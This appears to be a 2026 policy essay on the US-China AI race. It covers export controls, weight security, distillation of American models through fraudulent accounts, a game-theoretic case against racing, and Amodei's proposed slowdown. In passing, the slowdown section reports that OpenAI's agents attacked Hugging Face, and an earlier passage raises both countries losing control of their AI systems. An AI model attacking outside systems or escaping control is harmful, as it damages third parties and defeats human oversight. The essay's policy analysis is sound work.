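| Faster adoption at home | Nobody's | The United States gains even if China changes course |
| A crash AGI programme | The state's | Its main justification is a rival state that is racing |
| A negotiated slowdown | Both | The state must agree, and then make its firms comply |

Export controls come closest to a policy based purely on capability, although The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by Paul Triolo, connects them to the view that whoever reaches AGI first wins. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials under Trump came to disagree with that view. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's lead official on AI, preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, since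 an export ban would encourage China to make its own.

That dispute is mostly about how soon AGI will arrive. Every chip kept out of China counts if AGI is two years away, but there is a better case for keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia if it is twenty years away. US policy has shifted between these positions. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips angered national security experts in the same year that the administration promised to win the race. Washington later loosened the rules on the more powerful H200 as well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

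Controls could still backfire by changing what Beijing wants. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher US measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. In a rough calculation with the model, if controls cut *a* from 0.5 to 0.4 and *b* from 0.2 to 0.15 while *s* stays at 0.2, the total falls from 0.26 to 0.20. Beijing's reaction would outweigh this gain only if it pushed *s* above 0.44, more than double its starting value. This calculation leaves out a crisis over Taiwan, which could do far more damage than a few points' difference in the chance of Chinese AGI.

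Controls also cause shorter delays as methods improve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would get the result of a huge training run for almost nothing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite a five-level security scale, where a company at the top level could hold off a well-funded state's highest-priority operation. They say people generally put AI companies at level two or three, and that a quick fix of a few months is unlikely to get them to four or five.

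Better security is worth having whatever Beijing plans, because a stolen frontier model would be useful even to a ministry that only wanted smarter factories, or to a criminal gang. China's intentions do affect how much security is worth paying for, since only a very determined state would justify the cost of level five. Security should also come before any attempt to race, because without it a faster US programme would mostly produce more capable models for others to steal.

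Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without having its weights. A company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. The *China Bulletin* (2026), which staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in April, says that Chinese companies use fraudulent accounts and proxy services to distill American models on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of this, and the bulletin adds that Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu face accusations too.

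Before anyone outside DeepSeek could examine the finished V4, the staff predicted, based on earlier accusations, that the company would very probably use distillation for it as well. The accusers compete with the Chinese labs and lobby for tighter controls on them, but they also hold the account records, so they are the most likely to know. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation to their American counterparts as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

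Distillation is more likely to help Chinese labs reach AGI soon after an American lab does than to help them reach it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite it as a reason why catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. A lab that trains a model on Claude's answers can come close to matching Claude. But if Claude doesn't have continual learning, which Liang Wenfeng thinks AGI requires, the lab cannot get it that way.

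Stopping this distillation depends mainly on American companies. The bulletin notes that Chinese leaders have pressed labs to use domestic chips but have put no similar pressure on them over training methods. The leaders have little reason to, since distilled models serve the AI+ initiative well. American companies can make copying harder by watching for suspicious accounts and restricting who may buy access. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had banned companies with majority owners in China from using its models, wherever they operate. Such measures can't prevent all copying, because a model that millions of people can use will also answer somebody who is collecting training data.

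This also complicates the case for speed. In Lawfare, two critics of the AI race argue that knowledge about AI is "leaky", so racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind. Chinese labs can learn more from each stronger model that an American company sells.

### Adoption at home

If China is chiefly trying to spread AI through its economy, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind in using AI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes from the Five-Year Plan that Washington and European capitals must make the spread of technology a strategic priority too. VandeHei argues that if Chinese labs ever caught up, China would be better placed than the United States to put the technology to work at once. He cites figures showing that China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and a forecast that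 it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) turns this into an objection to the whole idea of leading in AI. He asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why models should count as decisive while manufacturing, energy and engineering talent are treated as secondary. His questions are hardest to answer when the lead is small. He acknowledges that a model that could automate most research might make the other strengths less important, but asks why anyone assumes that the United States would still control it.

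Promoting AI adoption in the US is a safe choice in that it does not depend on judging Beijing's intent. American hospitals and factories would benefit from good AI even if China's AI+ initiative failed. But adoption competes with research for chips, as Lin Junyang complained at Alibaba, so someone who expected AGI within two years might want less of it.

### The American case for a race

Chinese intentions matter most when the US is deciding whether to start a crash programme. In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Critics objected at the time that the report gave no substantive evidence that China was running such a race.

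Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier AI primarily to get there before others. They identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race.

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
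- Some other country or company is already racing, or probably will.

Evidence about China is mainly relevant to the last assumption. A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might make sense if another government had a similar project. But export controls and better security look like cheaper ways to respond to a few companies that are six to nine months behind and cannot get enough chips.

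The assumption about a decisive advantage is also doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels and suggest that a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, not just one level ahead. A writer for the Lowy Institute expects that Chinese labs could probably follow closely if American labs built superintelligence, and that the United States would lose its monopoly as it did with nuclear weapons. Both arguments could fail if AI sped up its own development so much that a lead of a few months amounted to many levels. Liang expects a gradual process, but he may be wrong.

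In an April 2026 bulletin, the commission's own staff described something less alarming than a race. They wrote that the Five-Year Plan calls for "multiple pathways to reach general AI", and that Beijing is probably hedging between approaches because it is short of computing power. They gave more space to China's weak consumer demand and government debt than to AGI.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", opened by saying that the United States was in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. Unlike the commission, the administration did not make AGI the goal of the race, and its measures were less like a Manhattan Project than the title suggests. According to Transformer, the plan would remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, discourage state laws on AI and get the government to buy more AI, all to get as much of the world as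 possible to use American technology.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the idea of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer gives some of the history. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. A year later, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Action Plan, in support of requests that included freer use of copyrighted training data.

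In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this habit, in which governments give up safety rules because they believe speed will make them secure. Abiri, a professor at Peking University's law school in Shenzhen, finds it in China as well as the United States.

These accounts are less independent than they seem. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and both academic papers against racing cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's work for the claim that China is not racing. A company's interest in a story also doesn't make the story false. OpenAI would have wanted cheap data and fast permits even if China had been running an AGI project.

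The better reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is what the Chinese labs have done. He and Loke wrote in 2025 that the race to AGI "is being run between U.S. companies". Since then, Yang Zhilin has told Moonshot's staff to overtake Anthropic, Kimi K3 has briefly come within a few points of the best American models, and Liang has put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into an AGI lab. Transformer counters that Chinese companies spend only a fraction of what Western labs do, comparing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. DeepSeek has since raised more than $20 billion in two rounds, so the fundraising gap is now less striking, although the money buys far fewer chips in China.

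Both sides can be right because they are talking about different actors. Chinese companies are competing for AGI as best they can, but the Chinese state has not joined them. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out the mistake of treating the companies' race as proof of a national one and then asking Congress for a national programme in response.

### Could the United States create the rival it fears?

A US crash programme might persuade Beijing to start one of its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely accepted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning in a payoff table. The left-hand number in each cell below is how well a country does if racing works as its supporters believe. The number after the arrow is the payoff adjusted for their objections that a race between two countries is more dangerous than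 supporters admit and that winning may not bring a decisive advantage.

| | The rival does not race | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country does not race | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| The country races | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

On the supporters' numbers, a country should race whatever its rival does. Racing gets it four rather than three if the rival holds back, and two rather than zero if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get two each when they could have got three each by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that with their corrections racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back and still does better if the rival races, so a country that could not influence its rival would lose nothing by racing.

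Their case therefore depends on US restraint making China less likely to race. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China would race if the United States did. On the corrected numbers, racing is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 to the United States. Holding back is worth more only if it lowers China's chance of racing below 40%, or below about 7% on the supporters' own numbers. These thresholds are rough, since the authors say that only the order of their payoffs means much, but they show how much the disagreement depends on a guess about how Beijing would respond.

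Supporters of racing usually assume that China would race anyway, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out. The record since 2024 does not support that assumption. China has not visibly mobilised for AGI, even though it had every reason to notice what American politicians were saying. The record also gives little support to the opposite theory, that American rhetoric provokes China into racing. China's Five-Year Plan gave AGI only 12 characters, even after a congressional commission had called for a Manhattan Project and the White House had declared a race. If the rhetoric does provoke Beijing, it does so slowly. A real US programme, with its own budget and chips, might have a stronger effect than speeches.

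The rhetoric may already have made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. At one meeting, Transformer reports, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line had made things very hard for those in China arguing for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes a plausible way US policy could change Chinese policy even if no one in the Politburo believes in AGI.

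In the model, provocation raises *s*. If a US crash programme raised *s* from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of Chinese AGI would rise from 0.26 to 0.35. If the chip shortage kept *a* at 0.3, the same change in *s* would raise that chance only from 0.22 to 0.25. The Americans who most fear what a mobilised China could do therefore have the strongest reason not to provoke it. Those who trust export controls to keep *a* low can worry less about provocation, but they also need a crash programme less.

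Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that competition with China is real but warns that a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of it could be far worse than the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* lists three ways this could happen: the United States might lose the race, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI systems they had built.

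### A slowdown that Beijing would have to enforce

Some of the people who had promoted the race asked for a slower one because they feared losing control. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies limit how fast they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Companies would continue training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had. The heads of OpenAI and xAI also called for a slowdown.

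Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law hindered them. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

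The first two steps don't require China's agreement, but they depend on what Chinese firms do. Amodei thinks an extra year or two to work on safety would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Chinese labs are only about six to nine months behind, so if American companies stood still for a year, Chinese labs could pass them even if Beijing had no interest in AGI. This is the strongest argument for the complaint in the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In practice, though, American companies would slow down rather than stop. Chinese labs would also have weaker American models to distill, which would slow their progress too if distillation has helped them as much as Washington believes.

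Amodei's solution is to hold the Chinese labs back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to refuse China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to stop smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. Anthropic had already argued, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. These measures make the first two steps safer for the United States but the third much harder to agree on, because to Beijing the proposal looks like a request to accept second place and help enforce it.

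In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring China to a mutual deal. They treat the Chinese state as the decision-maker, which is reasonable for a treaty. But a threat strong enough to work might also convince Beijing that AGI is worth a national effort, which would make an agreement more necessary and harder to reach.

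Diplomacy in September gave only faint signs of what Beijing might accept. According to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting that month. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's new name for AI. Neither the foreign ministry's polite response nor the commerce ministry's hostility to Amodei's essay shows what limits Chinese negotiators would agree to.

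A slowdown also needs a government that can make its companies comply, and Beijing has more practice at this than Washington. But China's rules on generative AI exempt models that a lab uses only internally, and the work that most needs slowing would happen inside the labs. Inspectors would have to see training runs and count chips at DeepSeek and Moonshot, and American labs would have to admit inspectors too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* calls this a key problem, since even if both countries could verify an agreement, they might not accept the monitoring it required.

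A state that wants AI mainly for its factories and hospitals could give up some frontier progress without much harm to its plans, because it could meet its 2030 targets with models not much better than today's. It might ask for relief from US sanctions in return. The labs would lose from such an agreement, which would restrict the research that Liang says his company exists to do. Beijing would have to enforce the slowdown against its most ambitious companies, and American negotiators would need to know what those companies wanted as well as what Xi had promised.
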